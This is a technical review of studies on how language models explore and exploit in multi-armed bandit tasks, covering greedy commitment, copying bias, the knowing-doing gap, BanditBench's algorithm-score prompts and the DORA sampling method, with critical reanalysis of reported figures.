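Harris and Slivkins (2025, revised 2026) removed exploration from the problem. They gave the model a finished history of every arm's reward in every round and asked it to name the arm with the highest average. The model makes only this one choice, so exploring has no benefit, and a wrong answer means that the model misread the history.

The basic puzzles have five arms. One arm, picked at random, gives a reward with probability $1/2 + \Delta/2$ and the others with probability $1/2 - \Delta/2$. Harris and Slivkins generated ten puzzles for each of ten values of $\Delta$ from 0 to 0.5, for a total of 100 puzzles per history length. The correct answer is the arm that did best in the record, even if by luck, so a puzzle with $\Delta = 0$ still has an answer.

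GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the history got longer and as the two leading arms got closer. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, answered every puzzle correctly at every length. A perfect score on 100 puzzles is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3 per cent, by the same calculation as for GPT-4's ten clean runs.

In the complete five-button game, GPT-4 chose the leading arm in only about half of the rounds when given a raw history. Its other choices could have been exploration or error. Since it also misses the leading arm when there is no reason to explore, error is the more likely explanation for many of them.

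The puzzles are easier than a real game in one respect. Every arm has the same number of results, so the model can find the arm with the highest average by counting rewards, without calculating the averages. In a real game, one arm may have been played 40 times and another three times.

### When the best arm depends on the context

The contextual puzzles add a short list of numbers, which the prompt describes as appearing on a television screen. Each arm $a$ has hidden weights $\theta_a$ and a constant $\gamma_a$, and its expected reward in context $z$ is

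$$\mu(z,a) = \langle z, \theta_a\rangle + \gamma_a,$$

that is, each number on the screen times its weight, added up, plus the constant. Suppose the blue button has weights 0.8 and 0.1 and a constant of 0.1, and the green button has weights −0.3 and 0.6 and a constant of 0. When the screen shows 0.5 and −0.2, blue is worth 0.48 and green −0.27. When it shows −0.5 and 0.6, blue is worth −0.24 and green 0.51.

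The model receives past contexts with the rewards of all the arms, then must name the arm with the highest expected reward for a new context. The noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of 1, larger than the typical difference between two arms, so answering well requires combining data from many rounds, and no method is always right.

Harris and Slivkins compared the language models with linear regression, which finds the weights and constant that best fit each arm's past rewards, then predicts each arm's reward in the new context. Because the rewards are linear, regression is close to the best any player could do here. The prompt did not mention the linear pattern, so the language models had to discover it. The printed prompt also describes the rewards as 0 or 1, although according to the study they have normally distributed noise. That could mislead a language model but not regression,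 which uses only the numbers.

With two arms and two numbers on the screen, GPT-5 models generally beat GPT-4 models of similar size, and larger models beat smaller ones, but all of them did worse than regression. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on a smaller puzzle with one number on the screen and 50 rounds of history. Performance fell with more arms, more context values or a longer history.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o did substantially better with a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run Python programs. GPT-4 with the interpreter even outperformed GPT-5.2 without it. This suggests that calculation was a large part of the difficulty, since the interpreter didn't change the data or the question. Harris and Slivkins did not test the interpreter with GPT-5 models, which they say were not set up for tool use at the time. That combination has the best chance of matching regression, because a model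 that can run code can fit the regression itself.

### Shortening the history

Long histories raise a further problem: they may not fit into the prompt. GPT-4 had room for only about 100 to 200 rounds and GPT-4o for 1,000 to 2,000. Harris and Slivkins tried three ways of shortening a history:

- Nearest neighbors: the prompt lists only the past rounds whose contexts are most like the new one.
- Clustering: a program sorts the past contexts into groups and reports each group's central context with each arm's average reward.
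- Both together: the program makes the groups, then reports only those closest to the new context.

The prompt presented the shortened list as if it were the whole history, without mentioning the selection or the averaging.

On a puzzle with two arms, two context values and 4,000 rounds, GPT-4 chose correctly about 80 to 90 per cent of the time with any of these summaries. Asking it to reason first lowered the range to about 60 to 85 per cent. The summaries helped less on a puzzle with five arms, five context values and 1,000 rounds. GPT-4o did little better with clustering than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. It reached about 50 per cent with nearest neighbors and 60 per cent with both methods combined, still far below the accuracy of regression.

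The combination probably did best because each method corrects a weakness of the other. A single neighboring round is relevant but very noisy. A cluster average is less noisy, but with a modest number of clusters in five dimensions, contexts with different best arms end up in the same cluster.

Harris and Slivkins also used the film recommendation task from *EVOLVE*, with 20 films, 200 rounds of history and 500 new users. The table gives the average rating of the chosen film, on a scale from 0 to 5.

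| History given | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-nano | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 rounds | 3.46 | 2.73 | 4.06 |
| The 10 most similar users | 3.83 | 3.86 | – |
| 10 clusters | 2.45 | 2.59 | – |
| The 5 closest of 40 clusters | 3.57 | 3.65 | – |

GPT-5.2 did much better than the much smaller GPT-5-nano when both read the full history. The two did equally well when given the ten most similar users, so the program that selected those users had removed the larger model's advantage. Summarizing with ten clusters gave worse results than using no summary. The task also suits regression, because the ratings come from a simplified model of users' tastes and the numbers in the prompt describe those tastes.

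### A text task that does not suit regression

A fairer comparison needs rewards that do not follow a linear formula and descriptions that a language model can understand, so Harris and Slivkins wrote a puzzle set in a room. The context gives the time of day, an animal, an item on the table, a tool, a food and the color of a button. The actions are to pet the animal, use the tool, eat the food, press the button or leave.

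The rewards depend on combinations of conditions. Using the tool has an expected reward of 0.9 if the tool is a key, the table holds a chest and the animal is not a bear. If there is no bear, a green button is worth 0.9 in the morning and 0.25 at any other time. Petting a cat is worth 0.3 in the morning or afternoon and 0.7 later in the day.

Linear regression, which cannot represent such combinations properly, chose correctly about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o still did clearly worse, with or without the summaries, and GPT-4o with the code interpreter did worst of all. Harris and Slivkins suggest that the model faces the same difficulty as before, because the rewards are still numbers and it must choose a method of analysis and carry it out correctly. The interpreter helps only with carrying out the method, so a model that chooses the wrong one still gets a wrong answer.

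Whenever the room contains a bear, leaving and eating tie for the highest expected reward, at 0.5, so the scoring would mark some sound choices as wrong if the answer key accepted only one of them. This would lower every score, including regression's, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A statistical method that allows for combinations could score above 70 per cent.

### Costs and delays

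The code interpreter raised the cost of one GPT-4 experiment from a few dollars to about $70, and its duration from under five minutes to more than six hours. On larger puzzles, Harris and Slivkins found GPT-5.2 too expensive and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano too slow. Regression took milliseconds to seconds on a laptop.

They also estimate that a typical request of 5,000 to 8,000 tokens takes 80 to 230 seconds, and that 100 requests take from half an hour to several hours. This looks too high for a model that answers without reasoning first. The estimate uses the speed at which models generate text, but most of those tokens are history, which models process much faster. A reasoning model that generates thousands of tokens before answering may well take that long.

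A perfect score on the five-arm puzzles is no evidence that a model will explore. The greedy rule, which always picks the arm with the highest average, would also score perfectly, yet it often stops trying the best arm permanently. In the other half of their study, Harris and Slivkins asked models to propose candidate actions for an algorithm to test, which is a different skill from deciding when to try an unfamiliar arm.

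### Too few arms tried

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for premature commitment by counting how many different arms a model tried. They tested Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model played 64 bandit problems for 50 rounds, choosing among colored buttons as the arms. It was given the raw history and asked to reason briefly.

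With ten arms, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of them on average and the two larger ones 65 per cent. The models did nearly all of this exploration in the first ten rounds and rarely tried a new arm afterwards. Without reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45 per cent. The models gave very high probabilities to arms that had already produced a good reward, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness.

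How much reward this loses depends on the arms. Schmied and colleagues drew each arm's mean reward evenly from between 0 and 1. The best of $k$ such arms has an expected mean of

$$\frac{k}{k+1},$$

which is 0.91 for ten arms, about 0.87 for six or seven and 0.80 for four. A player that tried only six or seven arms but correctly identified the best of them would lose about 0.04 per round compared with the best arm of all, or 2 over the whole game. Four arms would mean a loss of about 5.5.

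Picking the wrong arm among those tried can lose much more reward. In the main comparison, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, over three times the spread of the arms' means, so one reward is weak evidence of how good an arm is. By a rough calculation, a player that tried six or seven arms once each and stayed with whichever gave the highest reward would average only about 0.6 per round. A greedy player does somewhat better, because it leaves an arm when that arm's average drops below another's. The number of arms a model tries therefore indicates its tendency to explore, but not how much reward it loses.

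With 20 arms, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds, because UCB must use 20 of those rounds to try each arm once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game and do not count it as a success for the models.

They then compared seven ways to encourage exploration. Regret fell the most when the program made the model try every arm once before choosing freely, and the 27-billion-parameter model then almost matched UCB. They conclude that the model can choose well once it has information on every arm and that its main weakness is collecting that information. This is stronger evidence than the count of arms, because they changed the suspected cause and observed the result. But with ten arms and 40 rounds left, even UCB has little time for further exploration. A longer game would show whether the model goes back to an arm whose first try was unlucky.

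The names of the arms also affected exploration. When Schmied and colleagues labeled the ten arms with numbers instead of colors, the largest model tried almost 90 per cent of them, up from 65 per cent. With 20 arms, it tried 60 per cent. The researchers read this as the same trend, but the increase with ten arms suggests that part of the failure to explore came from the prompt. A numbered list may lead a model to try the arms in order.

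Telling a model directly to explore can also help. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared a prompt that stated only the goal with one that told the model to explore, in games with three and five arms. With the goal-only prompt, models often committed early to poor arms, apparently without inferring that they needed to explore. An instruction to explore had also helped in the three-arm game with misleading names, though a hint alone was not enough for GPT-4 with five buttons.

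The same early commitment appears when the options are other AI agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model delegated 50 tasks one at a time, choosing each time between a better and a worse peer. Over 30 runs, the models mostly settled on one peer within the first few rounds and chose it nearly every time, even though it was often the worse one. UCB usually found the better peer and still tried the other occasionally.

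### Copying the most frequent choice

A model that keeps pressing the same button may be responding to the button's rewards, or it may be continuing a pattern in the text, where one color name appears more often than any other. The planet games could not fully separate these explanations, because the planet a model kept visiting often also had the better record.

Schmied and colleagues separated greedy choices from "frequent" ones by writing the model's history themselves. They started with two to ten rounds of random play with ten buttons, repeated the last choice up to 100 more times, and then measured the probability that the model gave to each button. They counted choosing the most frequent button as greedy if it also had the best rewards, and as "frequent" only if the history contained a better button.

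The smallest model copied the most frequent choice 96 per cent of the time, and it became more certain as a button appeared more often. The largest model copied only 14 per cent of the time and became less certain with repetition. It had the other fault instead, mostly choosing the button with the best record. Schmied and colleagues suspect that models copy because training on text rewards them for predicting what usually comes next.

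Greedy choices respond to rewards, but a model that copies earlier actions can stay with a bad arm even after a better one appears in the record. Each repetition makes the next more likely, and more data would not correct this. In the published version of the study, Schmied and colleagues added the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and report that the biases persist in those models too.

### Correct figures and greedy choices

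To test the third possible cause, Schmied and colleagues prompted the 27-billion-parameter model to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate every button's score and choose accordingly. The model played 50 rounds in each of 64 games, which gave 3,200 replies of up to 2,048 tokens each.

A program read the scores from each reply and compared them with the true ones. The reasoning counted as correct if the same button had the highest score in both. The scores did not have to match exactly, because the model often got square roots and logarithms slightly wrong. The choice was "optimal" if the model picked the button with the highest true score. It was "greedy" if the model picked the button with the highest score among those already tried, while an untried button ranked higher. The table gives the share of all replies in each category.

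| Reasoning | Greedy choice | Optimal choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Schmied and colleagues summarize this as 87 per cent correct reasoning, although the top row adds up to 90 per cent and an appendix to the 2025 version gives 89. They give the share of greedy choices as both 58 per cent, which is the share of all replies, and 64 per cent, which is the share of replies with correct reasoning (58.1 / 90.3 = 0.64). After a correct calculation, the model made the matching choice only 24 per cent of the time. They call this difference between reasoning and choice the knowing-doing gap.

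Under these definitions, choosing the button with the highest score counts as optimal if that button has already been tried, so every greedy choice was made while some button had never been pressed. At least 65 per cent of the replies came from such rounds. A player that followed UCB with ten buttons would have pressed them all by round 10, a fifth of the way through the game.

UCB's bonus involves dividing by the number of times a button has been pressed, so an untried button gets an infinite score. When a button was untried, the model could get the reasoning right by writing "infinity" next to any button with a count of zero. At most 35 per cent of replies can have depended on comparing two finite scores, which requires arithmetic. The 87 per cent figure is therefore mainly evidence that the model knew the rule about untried buttons.

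Schmied and colleagues print one reply in full. Blue had been pressed four times and green seven. The model gave the remaining buttons infinite scores and noted that it would explore them later, but then wrote that green had the highest score and chose it, explaining that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try". The finite scores were also rough. For blue, the model wrote 1.17, but its own formula gives about 1.58.

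In this reply, the final choice matches the conclusion just before it, but that conclusion contradicts the scores. The program checks only the scores, so it counts the reasoning as correct even though the reasoning ends by naming the wrong button. This could be a failure to act on knowledge or just bad reasoning, depending on which part of the text one treats as the model's knowledge. Sorting the replies by the button named in the conclusion would show how often the final choice departs from the reasoning as a whole.

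The measure also defines a good choice as the one UCB would make. This is reasonable when the prompt demands UCB but not in general, because UCB favours untried buttons even with two rounds left, when pressing one is often a waste. Untried buttons also tie, because they all have infinite scores. Unless the program allowed for ties, it would count pressing any untried button except the one it ranked first as "other", so some of the 10.6 per cent may be good choices.

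*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with three arms and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and got very different figures. The model's reasoning was correct in only 13.7 per cent of steps, and it acted on that reasoning in 41.6 per cent of those. With only three arms, the model soon runs out of untried ones and has to compare finite scores almost from the start, which may explain much of the drop. But naming an arm at random would be right about a third of the time, so a rate as low as 13.7 per cent suggests that many replies had no readable scores or that the test was stricter. In this small model, wrong calculations were much more common than failures to act on right ones.

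### What has changed with newer models

Misreading a simple record is the failure that has clearly become less common. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often missed the leading arm, while GPT-5-mini found it every time. Progress on harder contextual puzzles was partial. The newest model in that study was GPT-5.2, and developers have released several generations since.

There is less evidence on the other two. Neither study gave the UCB exercise to a reasoning model, and Schmied and colleagues call for tests on frontier models. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on exploration by 2026 reasoning models in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. They had five such models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose batches of experiments from lists of chemical or protein variants.

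The models wrote about exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning texts, yet they chose candidates close to ones already in the history. A second language model rated how strongly each text expressed an intention to explore, and these ratings did not correlate with how new or rare the chosen candidates were. Telling the models to explore did not change their choices either.

Akke and colleagues conclude that the models were trying to explore but could not find the uncertain regions. To test this, they removed the raw history from the prompt and let the models see the data only through a statistical tool. The models then chose candidates about as uncertain as those picked by Thompson sampling. Part of this change may come from the tool itself, since it recommends candidates. Akke and colleagues answer that the models' stated intentions also began to match their choices more closely. The effect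 on the final results varied too much to measure.

This inability cannot explain early commitment in a five-arm game, where a summarized history clearly shows which arm has been tried least. A model that ignores that arm either fails to infer that it should try it or infers this but still chooses another arm.

Work outside bandits suggests that the last of these problems persists in strong models. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents in multistep tasks and found that failing to act on correctly read facts was the largest source of error for every strong system, including a reasoning model. It traces these failures to not combining the facts, being drawn to irrelevant details, or choosing the wrong next goal. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) moved pieces of reasoning from one decision to another in simple grid worlds and found that the action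 followed the transplanted text. The model also made some errors despite having the information it needed, but the measurements could not identify the cause of each error.

For bandits, a direct test would use a model that reads the record perfectly, such as GPT-5-mini, in the complete five-arm game. In each round, the experimenter could ask the model, in a separate request, which arm has the highest average and which has had too few tries to rule out. If the model answered both questions correctly and still never returned to the best arm, misreading could not explain the failure.

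## Trials that give the model summaries, algorithm scores or controlled sampling

A program can tally the history for a model that misreads it. If the model explores too little, the program can also calculate which arms are worth trying again or add randomness to the choice. Several groups have tested such help while still leaving the model to choose or rank the options. Their results show how much a program must do before a language model performs as well as a bandit algorithm.

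### BanditBench and its win rates

Nie and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on a collection of tasks that they call BanditBench. Its 16 ordinary bandit tasks combine four two-way choices:

- The game has five or twenty arms.
- Rewards are 0 or 1, or they come from a normal distribution.
- The task is easy or hard. With rewards of 0 or 1, the gap is 0.5 or 0.2. With normal rewards, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 or 3.
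- The arms are videos with meaningless codes such as "AA", or clothes with invented names such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals".

With normally distributed rewards, the hard version is the easy one with every number tripled, because the spread of the arms' means grows by the same factor as the noise. The two contextual tasks are film recommendation with ten films and with thirty, and each lasts 200 rounds.

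Two small open models from Google, Gemma 2B and Gemma 9B, played the ordinary tasks. The larger Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro played both kinds of task. Each combination of model and prompt played each task 30 times at temperature 1.

Averaging rewards over such different tasks would mean little, so Nie and colleagues count wins. For each task, they compare two players' total rewards over the 30 runs with a t-test, which estimates the probability of a difference at least that large if the players were equally good. A player wins if its average is higher and that probability is below 5 per cent; otherwise neither wins. A player's win rate is the share of its comparisons, over all tasks and opponents, that it wins.

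A win rate therefore depends on the opponents. On the ordinary tasks, 14 of the 33 players are versions of the weak Gemma models. A Gemini player that beat those 14 on every task and no other player would have a win rate of 44 per cent.

### Putting an algorithm's scores in the prompt

The models played with a raw history, with a summarized history, or with what Nie and colleagues call algorithm-guided support. In an ordinary bandit, this support works as follows:

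1. After each round, a program updates each arm's number of plays and average reward.
2. It calculates the arm's UCB bonus.
3. It writes both numbers beside the arm's name in the prompt, calling the average an "exploitation value" and the bonus an "exploration bonus".
4. The model names an arm.

To follow UCB, the model only has to add each arm's two numbers and name the arm with the highest total. In the earlier two-arm example, it would name arm B, whose total of 1.20 is higher than arm A's 1.00.

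The program does much more in the film task. For each film $a$, it fits a linear formula that predicts a user's rating from the five numbers $x$ describing the user's tastes. The two numbers in the prompt are the terms of the LinUCB score,

$$x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top (D_a^\top D_a + \lambda I)^{-1} x}.$$

The first term is the predicted rating, with $\hat\theta_a$ as the fitted weights, and the second is the bonus. The table $D_a$ has one row for each past user who received film $a$, so the bonus is large when few similar users have received that film. The constant $\alpha$ scales the bonus, and $\lambda$ keeps the fitted weights small when there are few data.

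The table gives the win rates in per cent. A summarized history has no simple equivalent in the contextual tasks.

| Help in the prompt | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Flash | Pro | Flash, films | Pro, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Summarized history | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 | – | – |
| Algorithm scores | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |

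UCB won 90.6 per cent of its comparisons on the ordinary tasks, and LinUCB won 96.4 per cent on the films.

On the ordinary tasks, the scores gave Pro no advantage over the summary. The difference between 60.0 and 59.6 per cent is two wins in 512 comparisons (32 opponents on 16 tasks). The summary already contains the average and the number of plays, and the bonus adds no new information about the arms.

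The scores had a much larger effect on the film tasks. Each player was compared with 14 opponents on two tasks, making 28 comparisons. Pro won 2 of them with the raw history and 18 with the scores, while LinUCB won 27. When Pro received the scores, the program had already done the regression, which Harris and Slivkins also found to be difficult for language models.

Nie and colleagues suggest that algorithm scores matter most when there are many arms. Flash's results fit this suggestion, as its win rate with the scores fell from 33.6 to 26.6 per cent with five arms but rose from 21.9 to 37.9 per cent with twenty. Pro showed the opposite pattern, gaining 20 percentage points with five arms and only 9 with twenty.

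The small Gemma models did worse with algorithm scores than with a raw history. They had few wins even with the raw history, so their results could not fall much.

### Why a model that only has to add still trails UCB

A player that added the two numbers correctly in every round would play exactly as UCB does. The win rates show that Pro did not, but they don't measure how much its choices differed from UCB's. For the games with rewards of 0 or 1, Nie and colleagues also report how often each player had chosen the best arm by various rounds. The last column in the table is calculated from their figures for rounds 750 and 1,000.

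| Player | First 100 rounds | All 1,000 rounds | Last 250 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 33% | 65% | 72% |
| Pro, scores | 12% | 24% | 26% |
| Pro, summary | 15% | 24% | 25% |
| Flash, scores | 14% | 17% | 17% |
| Flash, summary | 9% | 11% | 11% |
| Gemma 9B, scores | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Guessing would score 12.5 per cent, the average of one in five and one in twenty. Even at the end, Pro did only about twice as well as guessing. It won about 60 per cent of its comparisons, but against weak competitors.

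Pro explored at first. When given algorithm scores, its evenness after 100 rounds was 0.74, close to UCB's 0.82. But the evenness figures imply that Pro almost never played its least-chosen arm after round 250, whereas UCB's total plays of its least-chosen arm rose by about a quarter. Pro mostly settled on arms that were not the best.

One likely reason is that the printed prompts include no instruction to add the numbers, only the advice that a good strategy balances exploration and exploitation. Several also include an instruction not to explain, so the model has to compare up to twenty sums without writing them down. GPT-4 first succeeded on a summarized history with a prompt that called for reasoning. The temperature of 1 also adds some random choices.

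The scores themselves are also less helpful than UCB's rule in the printed examples. In one, four of five items of clothing have been tried once and the fifth has not been tried, yet the prompt gives all five the same bonus of 1.00. Adding the numbers would lead the model to repeat the one item that had earned a reward, while UCB would first try the untried item.

The program rounds the scores in the film prompt to three decimals, which causes a different problem. In a printed example, after four users, nine of the ten films have the same pair of scores, 0.010 and 0.000, so a model that adds them correctly still gets a nine-way tie. LinUCB uses the unrounded scores and can use differences that are lost in the prompt.

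Even clear instructions might not be enough. When Schmied and colleagues had a model calculate UCB scores itself, it usually chose an arm other than the one with the highest score, even when it had calculated the scores correctly. Running BanditBench with an explicit instruction to add the numbers, room to reason and a temperature of 0 would show how much of the shortfall comes from the prompt.

Nie and colleagues reach a more favorable view of Pro by fitting a curve to its regret,

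$$f(T) = \frac{c_1(\log T)^p}{\Delta} + \beta T + c_2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap. If $\beta$ is zero, there is no term that grows in proportion to the length of the game. They report that Pro came close to this with summaries or scores, though fewer players managed it on the hard tasks. However, a power of a logarithm can look like a straight line over 1,000 rounds. The curve's growth at round $T$ resembles that of $T^{\,p/\ln T}$, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. With $p$ near 7, regret would grow almost linearly at that point even with $\beta$ at zero. A player that still misses the best arm in three rounds out of four has not stopped making the same mistakes.

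### Worked examples of UCB's play

Nie and colleagues also tested few-shot prompting, putting five examples of UCB's play into the prompt. This is no longer zero-shot, although the model's weights stay the same.

With summarized histories, the examples raised Flash's win rate on the ordinary tasks from 34.8 to 50.2 per cent but lowered Pro's from 60.0 to 56.4. With raw histories, Flash's rate hardly changed but Pro's fell from 45.5 to 39.1. Examples from an easy five-arm game helped Flash more than examples from a hard twenty-arm game, even though the test included both kinds of game.

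The largest drop was Pro's on the films, from 64.3 to 25.0 per cent. According to the full list of players, Pro's examples there contained only raw histories, while its own prompt contained scores. With the same mismatch, Flash lost only one comparison, and it improved from 46.4 to 60.7 per cent when the examples also contained scores. Nobody gave Pro matching examples, so the result does not show that they would harm it.

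Nie and colleagues suspect that handwritten examples disrupt the reasoning of larger models, but this is hard to reconcile with prompts that forbid explanation. A simpler possibility is that the examples were confusing. One printed example lists clothes, asks which video to choose, and allows only the letters A to E as answers, yet the answer it gives is "Infinite Impeccable Jacket".

### Leaving failures out of the history

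A program can also help by choosing which parts of the history the model sees. In the text-sorting task of Monea and colleagues, the prompt does not list the categories. The simplest method adds every attempt to the prompt, marked right or wrong. The method mentioned earlier, run at temperature 2, keeps only the correct attempts. A third, run at temperature 1, includes a new random tenth of the correct attempts for each text.

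The table shows accuracy at the end, after 10,000 texts, on sets with 77 and 150 categories.

| History in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, 77 | Llama 3.1 8B, 150 | Qwen2.5 7B, 77 | Qwen2.5 7B, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 25% | 6% | 15% |
| Every attempt | 10% | 29% | 17% | 11% |
| All correct attempts | 65% | 84% | 57% | 80% |
| A random tenth of correct attempts | 66% | 81% | 72% | 84% |
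| Correct answers supplied by people | 85% | 94% | 86% | 96% |

The simplest method failed because of the wrong answers. When a model starts with an accuracy of 17 per cent, about five in six entries in its history are mistakes. Each mistake rules out only one of 77 categories, so it provides little information. It also puts a wrong category name beside a text that may resemble the next one. A model that tends to copy its earlier answers, as the smallest model of Schmied and colleagues did, could easily repeat the mistake. Monea and colleagues, whose models had to name a category directly, conclude that models do not learn well from errors unless, perhaps, they reason about them explicitly.

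Random selection made the wrong answers less harmful. When the random tenth came from all attempts, Llama still reached 46 and 58 per cent on the two sets. It reached 31 and 39 per cent when the prompt contained no verdicts. A gain of 14 points on 500 test texts is more than sampling error, although Monea and colleagues call such gains negligible. Seeing earlier texts and answers without verdicts seems to have helped somewhat, and the verdicts account for the rest of the improvement.

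Drawing a new set of examples each time also makes the model explore. Similar texts appear with different examples, so the model may try different categories without a higher temperature. Including too few examples gave the model little to learn from, and including all of them at temperature 1 produced too little variety.

Accuracy also rose more steadily with random selection. Monea and colleagues measured steadiness by the rank correlation between accuracy and time, which is 1 if accuracy never dips. For the Qwen model on 77 categories, the correlation was 0.99 with the random tenth and 0.69 with all correct attempts at temperature 2.

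This method takes a lot of computation because the model has to process an almost entirely new prompt for every text. On the 77-category set, Llama processed about 102 million tokens. Monea and colleagues reduced this to about half a million by keeping eight prompts and letting each grow at random, and Llama did almost as well. The performance of a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, collapsed when one of its eight prompts came to favor a single category and the bias spread to the others. It needed at least 32 prompts to learn.

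Leaving out failures works here because each text has one right answer and the feedback is reliable. In a bandit with random rewards, it would hide each arm's success rate, so an arm with six successes in ten tries would look the same as one with six in sixty.

### Drawing from a list of actions

Gurjar and colleagues control the randomness more directly with a method called DORA. Because a higher temperature may change only the wording of a reply, DORA draws from a list of complete actions instead:

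1. The program asks the model for a list of possible actions.
2. It scores each action using the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. The score is 0.8 times the average log-probability minus 0.2 times the variance of the log-probabilities, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the list. The second term penalizes actions that contain some very unlikely tokens.
3. It draws action $a$, with score $s_a$, with probability

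$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_a}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda s_b}}.$$

In bandit games, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 40 on a fixed schedule:

$$\lambda(t) = 40\,\frac{e^{5t/T}-1}{e^5-1}.$$

At first, the program is equally likely to draw any arm. In a game of 500 rounds, $\lambda$ is about 0.5 at round 100, 3 at round 250 and 15 at round 400. If one arm scores 0.3 higher than another, the program is 1.2 times as likely to draw the higher-scoring arm at round 100, 2.5 times at round 250 and about 80 times at round 400.

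The score measures how likely the model is to name an arm, not the arm's reward. The method therefore depends on the model identifying the leading arm from the summarized history, and the schedule sets how often the method follows that judgment.

The main test used Llama 3.1 8B on the five-arm problem with a gap of 0.2. Each setting had 20 runs of 500 rounds.

| Player | Rounds on best arm | Suffix failures | Regret |
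|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 10% | 90% | 90.0 |
| Temperature 1 | 13% | 85% | 86.9 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 68% | 0% | 34.6 |
| Temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 70% | 0% | 37.2 |
| DORA | 70% | 0% | 28.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 74% | 0% | 25.7 |
| UCB | 82% | 1% | 17.6 |

Most of the improvement over temperature 0 came from adding enough randomness of any kind. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced regret by 55 points, and DORA reduced it by another 6.

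Part of that further gain comes from avoiding unreadable replies, which earn nothing and each add 0.2 to regret. The reported rewards and regrets are consistent if about 3 per cent of replies were unreadable at temperature 1.5 and about 10 per cent with the falling temperature, and if the share of rounds on the best arm excludes those replies. With only readable replies, the falling temperature would have had a regret of about 30, almost the same as DORA's, so DORA's advantage over it on this problem came mainly from always making valid choices.

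DORA had a clearer lead in games of 200 rounds, where it chose the best arm 62 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent with the falling temperature. Gurjar and colleagues had tuned DORA's scoring weights on that problem, but even the worst weights they tried gave a lower regret (19.3) than the falling temperature (21.7). In a nine-arm game, DORA's regret was 45.9, about the same as the greedy rule's 46.7 and well above UCB's 30.8.

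DORA also must know the game's length in advance to set its schedule. A useful control would keep the schedule but replace the model's scores with the average rewards from the table. If this version performed as well, the language model would be contributing nothing in these games.

### Text games

Gurjar and colleagues designed DORA mainly for text adventures, in which the agent types commands such as "open the wooden door" and reads what happens. No program gives the agent a list of useful commands in these games. In the text-adventure version of DORA, the model first decides whether to explore. If it chooses to explore, it lists 20 commands and picks $\lambda$ itself, and the program removes any command the agent has already used in the same situation.

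The clearest gains were in TextWorld, a set of cooking games. The table gives scores as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Best other prompt | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.4 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1 | 50.2 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 62.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.0 | 71.1 |

With three runs per model, the standard errors are large, especially for Llama 3.1 8B (6.9 points). All four models also improved on a set of science tasks. DORA did not help on a collection of long published adventures, where no method scored above 6 per cent. In household tasks, three models rose from 0 to 2.8 per cent or stayed at that level, but 2.8 per cent is only one success in 36 attempts.

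Randomness alone cannot explain the TextWorld gains. Raising the temperature lowered scores, and Llama 3.1 8B scored zero at a temperature of 1.5. Gurjar and colleagues also kept the lists and the decisions to explore but drew commands from the lists at random, without using the commands' scores. Qwen's game score fell to 15.3, about half the 29.2 it achieved with a plain prompt. Most commands in a text adventure are useless, so an agent that explores needs a way to tell which untried commands are plausible, and the model's own probabilities provide one.

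The filter for repeated commands may account for another part of the gain. Llama 3.1 8B repeated a command in the same situation 612 times with a plain prompt and 185 times with DORA, although it chose to explore in only 4 per cent of steps. The filter prevents such repeats whenever the model explores. A trial that always took the most probable untried command would show whether drawing commands at random adds anything beyond the filter.

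### When the model has something to add

A program that calculates every arm's score can also pick the highest, so a language model has no useful role in ordinary bandits with numerical rewards. A model that follows the scores can at best match UCB, and one that departs from them will usually do worse unless it has information about the arms that the scores leave out. The arm names in BanditBench contain no such information. Testing Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 16 tasks could cost up to $1,391, while UCB needs only a few simple calculations per round.

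In the film task, reading a user's description also gives a language model no advantage, but this is by design. Nie and colleagues calculated the ratings from the users' taste numbers so that LinUCB's linear formula would fit. Once those numbers are known, a user's age and occupation add no information about the ratings. The description could matter if the ratings were real and no taste numbers were available.

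Language models have more to offer when the relevant information is in text or when nobody has listed the options. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, write that the models can supply a bandit system with representations of the context, prior knowledge and predictions of rewards. The sorting task uses the first two, since the model has to understand a customer's question and think of a suitable category. Monea and colleagues did not compare the model with a bandit algorithm that receives the texts in numerical form, so the size of the model's advantage on this task is unknown. In the text adventures, the model both proposes the commands and judges which are plausible.

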